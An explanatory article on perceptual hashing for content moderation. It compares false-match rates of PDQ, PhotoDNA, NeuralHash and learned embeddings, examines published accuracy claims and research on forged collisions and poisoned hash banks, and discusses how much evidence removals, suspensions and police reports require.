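| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 256 numbers | 75.5% | 21.2% |

The ordinary 64-bit pHash found 37.3%. When the researchers allowed only one false match per 100 million pairs, it had no usable threshold, because even requiring identical fingerprints produced too many false matches. If the bits were random, identical fingerprints would occur more than 100 billion times less often. Some of the pairs with identical fingerprints may have been variants of the same product, but that hardly explains the difference.

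Most of the missed copies had a changed layout. Nearly every method handled compression, resizing and colour changes well. But when the researchers cropped pictures to the middle 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while DINOv2-S did so 91% of the time and SSCD 98%. PDQ also failed when pictures were rotated by 15 degrees. Screenshots were the hardest for all methods. Even the best method ranked the right original first for only 18% of them, and the perceptual hashes did so for none.

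A change that nobody can see may also prevent a match. Embedding an invisible watermark moved the ISCC Image-Code, a hash defined in an international standard, beyond its match threshold for 62% of pictures, compared with 0.3% for PDQ. Audio fingerprints also handle some changes much better than others. Chromaprint, an open audio fingerprint, correctly identified every five-second excerpt from longer music tracks, but only about 1% of recordings whose pitch had been raised by two semitones.

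In the new benchmark, fingerprinting a million images cost about $1.29 with PDQ hashes and $0.66 with DINOv2-S embeddings on a graphics processor. Learned embeddings used to be much more expensive to compute than hashes, and a Facebook chart reproduced in Hypha's *Similarity at scale* still places them at the expensive end. Embeddings need more storage, at about 1,500 bytes per image for DINOv2-S compared with 32 for PDQ.

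### Checking matches a second time

A system can use one method to find candidate matches and another to check them. PixelMod, for example, matches pictures with PDQ and then compares the words in them. The second method helps most when it examines something the first does not.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tried a geometric check that looked for small details, such as corners, in both pictures and counted how many lined up. Requiring at least 12 to line up reduced PDQ's false matches from 267 to 134 among 26,820 lookups of unregistered pictures, while the share of copies found fell only from 49.5% to 48.1%. For DINOv2-S, false matches fell from 180 to 104.

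Removing the remaining false matches was much harder. To eliminate every false match that DINOv2-S made on the pictures used for setting the threshold, the check had to require 278 details to line up, and the system then found only 20.6% of copies. Many of the remaining false matches were between variants of a product, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. These pictures share details that line up, so the geometric check accepts them as copies.

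After pHash had removed about 21.6 million duplicates, Aubin and colleagues filtered the remaining images further, then ran a second method, SSCD, on those that were left. They treated pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 as copies, which removed another 5.22 million images, including crops, flips and watermarked versions. Because SSCD ran only on the remaining images, it could not restore any that pHash had wrongly removed. To reduce false matches, a moderation system has to check the matches themselves.

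SSCD also made false matches. It gave two bar charts from the same template a similarity of 0.92, although their data were unrelated. pHash would have caught this error, because it put the charts 20 bits apart. SSCD gave two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations a similarity of 0.91, and pHash did not help because it put them only 4 bits apart. A fact-checking label for such a picture depends on the quotation, so the software would have to read the words.

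### Choosing a tight or a loose threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm missed copies and false matches do. Loosening it makes sense as long as finding the extra copies does more good than the extra false matches do harm. If a match only sends a post to a reviewer, a false one may waste a minute of the reviewer's time. If a match closes an account or leads to a police report, a false one can do serious harm, so the threshold should be much tighter or a person should check the match first.

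The number of unrelated uploads also matters. With a geometric check requiring 12 details, DINOv2-S found 60.4% of copies and made false matches for 0.4% of unregistered pictures. A looser first stage raised those figures to 79.3% and 16.4%. At these rates, if a site receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 are altered copies of banked pictures, the tighter system finds 604 copies and makes about 3,900 false matches. The looser one finds 793 copies but makes about 164,000 false matches, which is more than 800 extra false matches for each extra copy found.

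Even the tighter system would be unsuitable for automatic removals, because most of its matches would be wrong. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 160,000 images. He considers avoiding high false-match rates the main challenge when software scans large amounts of data, and he leaves the choice of threshold to the user.

A looser threshold is easier to justify when missing a copy is very harmful and people can review the matches. For child sexual abuse material, a site might act automatically on very close matches and send more distant ones to trained staff. A tighter threshold gives only limited protection against people who deliberately create false matches, a problem discussed in a later section.

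### Testing the threshold on the right pictures

A threshold that works on holiday photographs may fail on product pictures or memes. Before the main test, the researchers removed thousands of near-copies, such as the same ring with a different stone. When they left these in and counted them as different items, the thresholds had to be so strict that every method found less than a quarter of the copies (last column of the benchmark table). This affected the results more than the choice of method did.

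Whether those near-copies are false matches depends on the verdict. If a moderator has banned a design, another phone case with that design should probably match, but it should not match if the verdict concerns one particular product. The people who label the test pairs therefore need to know what the verdict was about.

The test also needs enough independent examples. For video, Kazempourradi and colleagues set thresholds meant to falsely match 1% of unregistered queries. On new clips, the rate was between 3.2% and 6.8%, depending on the method. They had used 500 queries to set the thresholds, but these were versions of only 20 clips, many from the same few films. Testing 25 versions of one clip adds little information about the false match rate for other clips.

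Some hashes give different results on different computers. In a test that hashed the same 200 files on two types of processor, Wavehash produced different fingerprints for 14% of them, with up to 31 of the 64 bits changed. PDQ and pHash gave the same results on both machines.

A site can start with the threshold recommended by a method's developers, as Aubin and colleagues did with SSCD. The developers' value of 0.75 gave 90% precision on their own test set, so one match in ten was wrong. Aubin and colleagues then inspected pairs from their own collection in narrow bands of similarity to find where pairs stopped being copies and were only similar pictures. For moderation, the most useful pairs to inspect are the closest unrelated ones, such as two memes on the same template or two screenshots from the same app, because random pairs seldom come near the threshold.

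## Estimating how many unrelated items will match

Even if two unrelated pictures almost never match, a large site can make false matches every day, because its software compares each upload with the whole bank. The expected number is

expected false matches ≈ uploads × bank size × p

where p is the chance that one unrelated upload matches one banked item. For example, 100 million uploads and a bank of 1 million items make 10¹⁴ pairs. If p is 1 in 10 billion, the site should expect about 10,000 false matches.

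Doubling the bank doubles the number of false matches, even if the software and threshold stay the same. In *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), Hany Farid, who helped Microsoft develop PhotoDNA, put the IWF's collection at more than a million image hashes in 2021. The IWF now has 3.2 million, so a site that uses the whole list should expect about three times as many false matches per upload as in 2021.

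The formula gives an average, and the actual number can be far from it. If an innocent photograph happens to match a banked one and then goes viral, every copy of it will match too.

### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

It is often unclear whether published accuracy figures are per upload or per pair. With a bank of 1 million items, the two readings differ by a factor of a million. The best-known figure is from Farid's (2019) testimony to a US congressional committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*. He gave PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but did not describe a test or define an error.

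Farid also said that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. If his error rate is per upload, a site that size would make one false match every 50 days. If it is per pair, the site would make 20,000 false matches a day against a bank of 1 million items. He probably meant per upload, since he compared the figure with an image classifier that was wrong about one time in ten.

The number had been a target 11 years earlier, in requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a study by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, quotes these requirements. Any system had to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion as child pornography and get at least 99% of classifications right. When an interviewer raised the requirements in SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes*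 (2021), Farid agreed that they were "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would still be impossible to meet. He seems to have been thinking of software that recognises new abuse images, which is harder than matching known ones, so he was not necessarily contradicting his testimony.

Early claims about PhotoDNA were more modest. When Facebook adopted it in 2011, iTnews' *Facebook deploys PhotoDNA to scan for child abuse material* reported Farid's estimate as between 1 in 2 billion and 1 in 10 billion. ICMEC, an international child-protection organisation, has used the 1 in 10 billion figure. Microsoft's *500 million friends against child exploitation* reported that the company had checked more than two billion images and found about 2,500 matches, with "zero false positives".

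That is a good result, but the test was too small to support a rate of 1 in 50 billion uploads. If a test of n images produces no false matches, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For two billion images, that is 1 in 670 million. To support a rate of 1 in 50 billion, Microsoft would have needed to check about 150 billion images without a false match.

The figure is still in official use. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse material, gives PhotoDNA's false-match rate as no more than 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing", and its source for that rate is Farid's testimony.

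### What Apple's one in a trillion counts

When Apple announced in 2021 that it would scan photographs uploaded to iCloud, it put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. That figure relied on requiring about 30 matches before flagging an account, a safeguard covered in a later section, so we can learn little from it about how often single pictures wrongly match.

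Apple (2021) compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse material with hashes of NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. For planning, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million uploads. Apple described this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured rate.

A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced no false matches. By the 3/n rule, the true rate for such images could still be as high as 1 in 167,000, six times what Apple called its worst case. *ftpsi parameters*, a critique by the privacy research group Open Privacy, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the photographs in the larger test, and added that NeuralHash might behave differently on different kinds of images.

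### The test on celebrity faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash treats some images very differently. They used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and the same number of pictures without people. Nobody had altered these pictures to make them match, unlike those used for the deliberate collisions in the next section. The researchers looked for matches among all the pairs in each set, about 20 billion per set, and judged the matching pictures by eye. They counted doubtful cases as true copies, which made the hashes look more accurate.

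For NeuralHash, the researchers counted only identical fingerprints as matches, which is the strictest possible threshold. They also blurred the faces to different degrees, partly because abusers may blur pictures to hide their identity.

| Pictures | Collisions between unrelated pictures | Known copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | not reported |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 64.7% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 65.9% |
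| Faces, only the face area blurred | 6 | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 47.3% |

Portraits are an extreme case of the similar layouts described in the previous section. For pictures without people, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces 61 did. If the bits were independent apart from this skew, the researchers would have needed about 2⁴³·⁵ (12 trillion) unblurred faces to expect a collision. They found one after about 70,000, so most of the shortfall must come from bits that vary together. Indeed, 14% of the pairs of bits agreed noticeably more or less often than chance would predict, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

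Matching similar pictures with PhotoDNA requires measuring the distance between their fingerprints, because only identical pictures are likely to have identical fingerprints. The researchers subtracted one fingerprint's 144 numbers from the other's, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. Microsoft has not disclosed its own method or threshold, so they used thresholds of 150 and 175, which Steinebach had recommended.

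At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA made one false match among the unblurred faces, between two pictures at a distance of 144. At 175, it made 32, involving 64 different pictures, so no single photograph was responsible for more than one. It missed 24.1% of the known copies at 150 and 17.8% at 175. It made no false matches among the pictures without people.

The missed copies need careful interpretation because the researchers' examples of true copies include photographs with different filters and photographs with very close poses, and PhotoDNA's designers might not expect the latter to match. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach made the copies himself. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched about 99% of the recompressed or resized pictures, but only 16% of those with nine rows of pixels cropped from the top and nine columns from the left.

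### Equivalent hash size

To estimate what would happen with more pictures, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel converted their counts into an "equivalent hash size". This is the length at which fingerprints made of independent random bits would match for unrelated pictures as often as the real hashes did. Two random n-bit fingerprints are identical with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a hash that falsely matches a pair of unrelated pictures with probability p has an equivalent size of n = −log₂ p bits.

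After setting aside 4,629 duplicates, the researchers had 197,970 faces, which make about 19.6 billion pairs. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA had one false match in 19.6 billion pairs, which gives it an equivalent size of 34.2 bits. At 175, it had 32, or about 1 in 610 million, which gives 29.2 bits. NeuralHash had an equivalent size of 30.7 bits for unblurred faces and 26.0 for heavily blurred ones.

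These numbers are far below PhotoDNA's actual length of 1,152 bits, partly because hashes can match without being identical. Even the random 64-bit fingerprints in the previous section had a 1 in 100 million chance of matching at a threshold of 10 bits, which gives them an equivalent size of 26.6 bits. The equivalent size describes a hash at one threshold on one kind of picture, so it can't serve as a general quality score.

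### Why Steinebach found no false matches

Steinebach's tests were much smaller than the newer study's, which may explain why he found no false matches at thresholds up to 200. In one, he compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with one another, or about 2 million pairs. The first false matches appeared at a threshold of 225. In the other, he compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with the rest of a collection of 160,000, or about 96 million pairs. The closest pair was a colour photograph and its black-and-white version. The next closest, at a distance of 221, seemed to be two shots from the same series.

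Steinebach's experiments covered 98 million pairs in total, 200 times fewer than the face test. Even if all his pictures had been as easy to confuse as the celebrity portraits, he should have expected only 0.16 false matches at a threshold of 175 and 0.005 at 150, so the two studies are compatible. He called his experiments minimal compared with practical use and warned that services checking billions of images a day might need a lower threshold.

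He was also sceptical of an even stronger claim, which he attributed to an NCMEC study, that PhotoDNA's false-match rate is below 1 in a trillion. He suspected that this figure mixed measurements with mathematical assumptions.

### From the face test to a large site

Suppose a site has a bank of 1 million pictures and receives 100 million uploads, none of them copies of those pictures. The table converts the published figures to that scale, except that Apple's rows use the size of NCMEC's collection at the time of Apple's test.

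| Assumed rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, 1 in 50 billion uploads | 0.002 |
| PhotoDNA, 1 in 50 billion pairs | 2,000 |
| PhotoDNA, face test at 150 | about 5,000 |
| PhotoDNA, face test at 175 | about 162,000 |
| NeuralHash, Apple's test | 3 |
| NeuralHash, Apple's planning assumption | 100 |
| NeuralHash, face test (unblurred) | about 57,000 |

The rows for the face test assume that every upload and every banked item resembles a celebrity portrait.

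Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate a higher false positive rate for 100 million images at a threshold of 150, 0.51% or about 510,000 images, because they count images in one growing set that match any other image in that set. A moderation system compares uploads only with the bank, so the rate for this site is 5,000 in 100 million, or 0.005%. That is the same as the researchers' estimate for a set of 1 million, where each image is also compared with about a million others.

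Their conclusion that the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher than 1 in 50 billion also depends on the denominator. It is right if the claim is about uploads. At a threshold of 150, an upload that resembled the face set would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of falsely matching something in a bank of 1 million. But if the claim is about pairs, we would expect 0.4 false matches in the face test, so finding one is not surprising. At 175, the claim is wrong either way, since the rate per pair was about 80 times higher.

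### How far to trust the extrapolation

The estimate of 5,000 depends on a single pair of photographs. When a test finds one rare event, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.57. The site could therefore have anywhere from about 130 to 28,000 false matches, even if all its pictures resembled the face set. The estimate for 175 is much more precise because it uses 32 pairs, and its interval is roughly 110,000 to 230,000.

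A bigger problem is that the face set consists of celebrity portraits, while the bank holds abuse imagery and most uploads are not portraits. If only 10% of uploads and 10% of banked items resemble the face set, and other pairs never match, only 1% of pairs can produce a false match, and the estimates fall to about 50 and 1,600.

Other pairs might still match occasionally. The researchers found no false matches among 20.5 billion pairs of pictures without people, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 1 in 6.8 billion, or up to 15,000 false matches for this site. The test is big enough to show that NeuralHash does worse on faces, since a split of 12 false matches to 0 is unlikely to be luck. For PhotoDNA at 150, the split was 1 to 0, which is too small to show a difference.

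Companies' own figures suggest that the false-match rate is well below the face test's rate on ordinary traffic. According to the European Commission, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material. If Microsoft compared all of them with a bank of 1 million at the face test's rate for 150, it should have had nearly 500,000 false matches. LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, processed over 22 million images from the EU that year. By the same calculation, it should have had about 1,100 false matches, but it identified only one image.

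These comparisons are not conclusive, because the companies may have left out matches that reviewers rejected and some items were videos. Still, it is hard to believe that Microsoft's reviewers rejected about 19 false matches for every item they confirmed.

Microsoft may also use a threshold below 150, though a lower threshold finds fewer copies. In Steinebach's test, lowering it from 150 to 100 reduced the share of lightly compressed copies found from 98.8% to 90.6%.

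Apple's test avoids most of these problems because it used a real bank of abuse imagery. A site can do the same by running a random sample of its uploads against its own bank and having people check every match. This measures the rate of false matches per upload without any assumptions about faces. The sample has to be large, since Apple's 100 million photographs produced only three false matches. The site should repeat the test as the bank grows.

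### What Meta's 0.12% measures

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's estimates are not comparable to the 0.12% error rate that Meta reported for 2024, although the researchers describe them as in line with it. According to Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025), its software detected about 1.5 million pieces of abuse material in private message threads that included an EU user. Meta acted on these and later restored about 1,800. Dividing 1,800 by 1.5 million gives 0.12%, so Meta's rate is the share of removals that it reversed. The researchers' estimates are shares of all images, most of which match nothing.

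The share of matches that are wrong depends heavily on how many true copies people upload. Suppose the site in the example made 5,000 false matches. If users had also uploaded a million true copies, about 0.5% of the matches would be wrong. With only 10,000 true copies, a third would be wrong, even though the software would be just as accurate. Meta did not give the number of files it scanned, so nobody outside the company can convert its 0.12% into a rate per upload.

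Even as a share of removals, the published 0.12% leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, although Meta also audits daily samples. Users appealed about 76,900 removals, and Meta restored 2.3% of those, or about 1,800. But some of the 1,800 may have been correct matches to items that should never have been in the bank.

Google's figures are closer to what a site needs to know, because they come from human review of matches. In 2024, reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that its software had flagged (0.54%). In 2023, they did not confirm 18 of 1,576 (1.14%). These are still shares of matches rather than of uploads, and with so few errors, the difference between the years may be due to chance.

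### How Apple and Microsoft responded

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to both companies. They report that Apple reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. Apple had already cancelled its plan to scan users' photographs in December 2022, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and the company has not explained what it is for.

Apple replaced the Mac version around the end of 2023, also without explanation. The new version made 12 false matches among the unblurred faces, the same number as before. False matches rose from 6 to 90 among faces with only the face area blurred, and from 270 to more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

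The researchers describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and focused on fixing the shortcomings. They also confirm that their PhotoDNA results, obtained with leaked code, are accurate for the version now in use. They could not repeat the test on real abuse imagery. They asked organisations that have access to it, but had received no positive reply by the time they submitted the paper.

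## Preparing for false matches made on purpose

The rates in the previous section are for pictures that match by accident, so they don't predict what happens when someone tries to make two pictures match. Since 2020, researchers have done this with pHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, altering pictures so that their fingerprints match those of quite different ones. The same research shows that people can also alter banned pictures to avoid a match.

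### What researchers have shown

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Facebook researchers Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) tested nine 256-bit hashes, including three conventional ones, such as pHash, and six that used neural networks. Knowing exactly how each hash worked, they gave unrelated pictures identical fingerprints in 94% to 100% of attempts. Among pictures not altered to match, the rate was at most 0.2%.

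Partial knowledge of a hash was also sometimes enough to make a collision. But collisions made for a conventional hash rarely worked on a neural one, or the other way round. The researchers recommended that companies keep their hashes secret or, more practically, combine the two kinds.

Apple announced its scanning plan at the beginning of August 2021. On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working reconstruction of Apple's NeuralHash, taken from iPhone software. Somebody else announced a collision within hours, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021).

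Apple replied that the version of NeuralHash found to have collisions was a generic one and not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). It added that human reviewers and a second, private hash on its servers would check any matches. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

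PhotoDNA's design was still confidential, but a copy of the software had leaked. *Squint Hard Enough*, presented by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues at the 2023 USENIX Security conference, showed that someone who could run a copy could create false matches without knowing how the software worked. The researchers tried to create false matches between 30 random pairs of pictures. With PhotoDNA, they succeeded for 17 pairs at first and for 90% with the best version of their method, and each attempt took about four hours. With PDQ, they succeeded for all 30.

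The PDQ result depends on a match threshold of 90 bits, far above the recommended 31. The researchers could also produce identical PDQ fingerprints, but the altered pictures then had obvious visual noise. A tight threshold therefore doesn't prevent forgery, though it can make forged pictures easier for people to spot. The researchers told Facebook and Microsoft about the attack and did not publish their code for it.

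In March, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) went further in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, giving a mathematical description of a function that produces the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Their attacks based on this description had success rates close or equal to 100% and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

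Counting only identical fingerprints can understate the danger of deliberate false matches. In tests of six hash configurations on the same 500 images, attacks on 64-bit pHash produced an identical fingerprint 42.2% of the time, but produced one within a match threshold 99.4% of the time. PDQ and a 256-bit pHash were more resistant, at least to the attack methods tested.

All these rates come from laboratory tests of the hash alone, in which forged pictures did not have to get past a second hash or a reviewer. The rates therefore measure how weak the hashes are, not how often an attack on a real service would succeed.

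### Who gets hurt

The most direct victim is an innocent person who receives a harmless-looking picture. Suppose somebody sends a colleague a joke picture whose fingerprint matches a banked abuse image. The colleague saves it, and the phone copies it to online storage, where software finds the match. If nobody checks the match properly, the colleague could lose the account or face a police report. According to Prokos and colleagues, companies often ban reported users even when the police conclude the match was false.

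Requiring several matches before acting protects less well against deliberate false matches than against accidental ones. Apple assumed that false matches were accidental when it put the odds of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion. Somebody who can forge one matching picture can probably forge the 30 or so needed to flag an account, so those odds don't apply to a deliberate attack.

Forgers can also target the reviewers. If each match takes a minute to check, 10,000 forged matches would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's working time. Genuine cases would wait in the same queue. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought forgers could do no more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images until they implement a filter".

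Such a filter is hard to build. If the company sets its software to ignore the forged picture's perceptual hash, the software may also miss the real abuse image, since the two hashes match. The company could instead block the forged file by its cryptographic hash, but that would catch only identical copies.

The third danger is a poisoned bank entry. Young and colleagues describe an item that somebody alters before it enters the database, so that the software will falsely match it to another person's picture. For example, somebody might alter a real piece of terrorist propaganda to match a photograph from an opposition party's campaign. A reviewer sees the propaganda and rightly bans it. The software then removes the campaign photograph wherever anybody posts it.

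Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer described the same risk in 2020. It can do more damage than a forged upload because the victims don't have to receive a special file. The ordinary campaign photograph matches, and if companies share the bank, the photograph may disappear from all their sites. Checking the original verdict would not reveal the problem, since that verdict is correct.

Prokos and colleagues add that a poisoned entry could be used for surveillance. If an encrypted messaging service reports matches, anyone with access to the reports could learn who was sending the campaign photograph.

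### A second hash, and keeping both out of reach

Apple said, in a passage quoted by the security blog Educated Guesswork, that it had chosen an independent second hash to reject pictures that somebody had altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. In the Facebook study, collisions rarely carried over between conventional and neural hashes, which suggests that this can work.

Requiring a match on a second hash should also help against poisoned entries, if the bank stores both hashes of each item. The altered propaganda image would match the campaign photograph on the first hash but probably not on the second.

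The two hashes have to make different mistakes, not just produce different codes. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* gives the example of a second hash that scrambles the output of the first. Its codes look nothing like the first hash's codes, but any two pictures that collide on the first hash also collide on the second. The post suggests that Apple publish figures on how much its two hashes overlap, which would let outsiders judge the protection without seeing the secret hash.

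The second hash also has to stay secret, because someone who can run both hashes can try to forge an image that matches under both. Keeping the second hash on the company's servers makes this harder. The bank has to stay secret too, since a forger needs to know which fingerprints to aim for. Neither secret is completely safe. PhotoDNA leaked despite its confidentiality agreements, and anyone who has a banked image and a copy of the hash can compute that image's fingerprint.

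Keeping a hash secret also prevents outside researchers from checking it. Apple put NeuralHash on its devices partly so that they could confirm it behaved as described. Some governments want encrypted messages to be scanned on users' devices, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that a hash used this way cannot remain secret. They consider it a hard open problem to design one that resists people who know how it works.

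### Controlling what enters the bank

Apple assumed that pictures other than abuse material might get into its bank, either by mistake or because somebody had pressured a child-safety organisation. It therefore planned to use only hashes that at least two such organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. This is a good defence against one government that wants to search for a political picture, but it also leaves out any genuine abuse image that only one organisation has found.

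The rule is less effective against a poisoned entry. The altered image really shows abuse, so two honest organisations could both find and bank it. Young and colleagues recommend access controls, logging and backups for the database. Those measures help if somebody breaks in, but an image that passes an honest review enters through the normal route.

A bank's operator could reduce the remaining risk by comparing each new entry with a large collection of widely shared, harmless pictures before using it, and looking more closely at any unexpected match. This would not protect unpublished pictures, so operators also need a quick way to remove an entry later. If they have an unaltered copy of the banned item, they can bank that instead to keep the legitimate ban in force.

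### What hardening does to collisions

Another approach is to make the hash itself more robust. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presents such a method for learned hashes. The system repeats each comparison with random noise added to both pictures and takes the majority result. It also slightly changes the reference picture before publication. The method is meant to stop people from avoiding a match, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate collisions.

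They did check whether the method made unrelated pictures match more often. For most of the eight hashes it made little difference:

| Hash | Unrelated pairs that matched before | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, DINOHash, SSCD, SimDINO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| HybridHash | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| C-PDNA | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These percentages are too coarse to judge a large bank by. If 0.3% of pairs falsely match, each upload would falsely match about 3,000 entries in a bank of 1 million. Even a rate that rounds to 0.0% could be as high as 0.05%, or 500 entries per upload.

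The last two hashes in the table come from *CertPHash*, a 2025 project by Yang, Liu and colleagues that trained hashes to give mathematical guarantees of robustness. In the configuration that Sun and colleagues tested, C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated pictures. Nobody can evade such a hash, but it is useless for moderation. A claim that a hash is robust therefore means little unless its false-match rate is also reported.

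The August method is also hard to use for abuse images. A photographer or news agency can let a platform adjust a picture before publishing it, but nobody can do that for abuse images that criminals have already circulated. The repeated comparisons also need the reference picture as well as its fingerprint, and most companies cannot legally keep abuse images for this purpose.

### Does human review make these attacks harmless?

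Some people argue that deliberate false matches matter little if a person reviews each match before any action is taken. A reviewer can see that a joke is not abuse, even without the banked image for comparison, and will reject the match. Apple made the same argument about wrong entries in the bank. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, it said they would have no effect unless somebody also told its reviewers which innocent pictures to flag and coerced them to do it.

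This argument is strong when the company already holds the pictures and reviews each match before acting, because a forger would then have to deceive the reviewer as well as the software. But the reviewer has to check the uploaded picture, not just confirm that the bank entry is illegal, because a poisoned entry can be illegal and still produce a false match.

The argument is weaker when the company acts first and reviews later. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that reviews and appeals can take a long time, and that people may meanwhile lose access to their accounts and data and suffer damage to their reputations. Forgers can lengthen the delay by adding to the queue. If a forged picture takes seconds or minutes to make on a laptop, making it may take the forger no longer than reviewing it takes the company.

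In encrypted services, human review adds to the harm of a forged match. Prokos and colleagues object that end-to-end encryption exists to keep the company from seeing what people send, and a forged match could expose a private picture to its staff. To show that staff are not always trustworthy, they cite the 2019 prosecution of Twitter employees for allegedly spying on critics of Saudi Arabia. If a reviewer rejected the match, the sender would be protected from a police report, but someone at the company would already have seen the picture.

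Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or expect the software to be right, as the next section discusses. Human review is still the best single defence against false accusations, but a company that relies on it needs enough reviewers to handle a sudden increase in matches. It should also leave accounts open until the reviewers have finished.

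## Deciding what a match may trigger

A wrong match can delay someone by a few minutes or make them lose their account, depending on what the company lets the software do. The main responses, from mildest to most severe, are to send the item to a reviewer, pause the upload, attach a label, remove the post, suspend the account and report the user to the police. The company should require better evidence for responses that do more harm when they are wrong or are harder to undo.

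### How much evidence each response needs

The last column of this table is a reasonable minimum, not an industry standard.

| Response | Harm if it is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a reviewer | Wasted staff time, and a stranger sees the item | Mostly | Any match, even at a loose threshold |
| Pause the upload | Delay | Yes | A match at a moderate threshold, if review is quick |
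| Attach a label | Lost readers and reputation | Only the label | A verdict that holds for every copy, and a check of any words in the item |
| Remove the post | Lost speech | Yes, if the company keeps the file | A very close match to a reviewed entry, or a person's decision if context matters |
| Suspend the account | Lost contacts, files or income | Partly | A person has confirmed the violation |
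| Report to the police | Investigation, search or arrest | No | A person has looked at the uploaded file itself |

A simple calculation helps to decide which responses can be automatic. Let p be the chance that the copied verdict is right for this particular post. Let B be the harm that acting immediately prevents if the verdict is right, and H the harm it does if the verdict is wrong. Acting immediately does more good than harm if

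p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

If B and H are equal, the verdict only has to be more likely right than wrong. If H is 99 times B, the company needs to be 99% sure.

B should include only what the company gains by not waiting for a reviewer. Removing abuse material immediately can prevent a lot of harm, because other users may save copies within minutes. But once the software has blocked the upload, suspending the account immediately usually adds little, and a wrongful suspension can do serious damage. Suspensions can therefore nearly always wait for a reviewer.

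All three kinds of error lower p, but a tighter threshold reduces only false matches. Even with the tighter system, p was only about 13% in the earlier example of a site with a million uploads.

Applying a label should require more evidence than its apparent mildness suggests, because most people who saw Facebook's COVID-19 labels did not go on to view the post. If a system mistakenly labels a newspaper's report on the day the story matters, removing the label a week later will not recover the lost readers.

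Police reports need the most care because a company can withdraw a report but can't undo a search of somebody's home. According to Ofcom (2023, updated in July), social media and other user-to-user services have had to report all previously unreported child sexual abuse content they detect to Britain's National Crime Agency since 7 April 2026. Services based abroad have to report only content linked to the UK. An innocent picture that matches by mistake is not abuse content, but the company can't know that until somebody looks at it.

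Whether a person looks at a file before reporting it can also affect what the police may do with the report. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported email attachments because they matched images its staff had judged earlier, but nobody at Google had opened the attachments. A federal appeals court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening them. Other American courts have disagreed.

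Checking every file is a heavy burden for a service that finds thousands of copies a day, and it exposes staff to more abuse material. A service has a reasonable case for skipping the check when a cryptographic hash shows that a file is identical to one that several analysts have verified. A perceptual match is weaker evidence, so a person should look at the file.

### How Discord's upload pause became a ban

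In early July 2026, users of the chat service Discord complained that it had banned them for posting harmless pictures of grids. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* mentions chessboards, game textures and inventories from the game Minecraft, which show a player's belongings in rows of squares. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also mentions spreadsheets. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports one user's claim that a Minecraft screenshot had led to a permanent suspension for alleged child sexual abuse material.

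*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a forum post by donn, reproduces a thread on X in which Discord's support team explained the bans. Discord's software compares content with known harmful material and flags anything similar. The company knew that this could produce false matches, so a match was supposed to pause the user's uploads while staff checked it. Because of a bug, the software banned the account instead.

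The staff checked the pictures and cleared the accounts, but the same bug then prevented the software from lifting the bans. Some people may therefore have stayed banned for weeks after the staff had cleared them.

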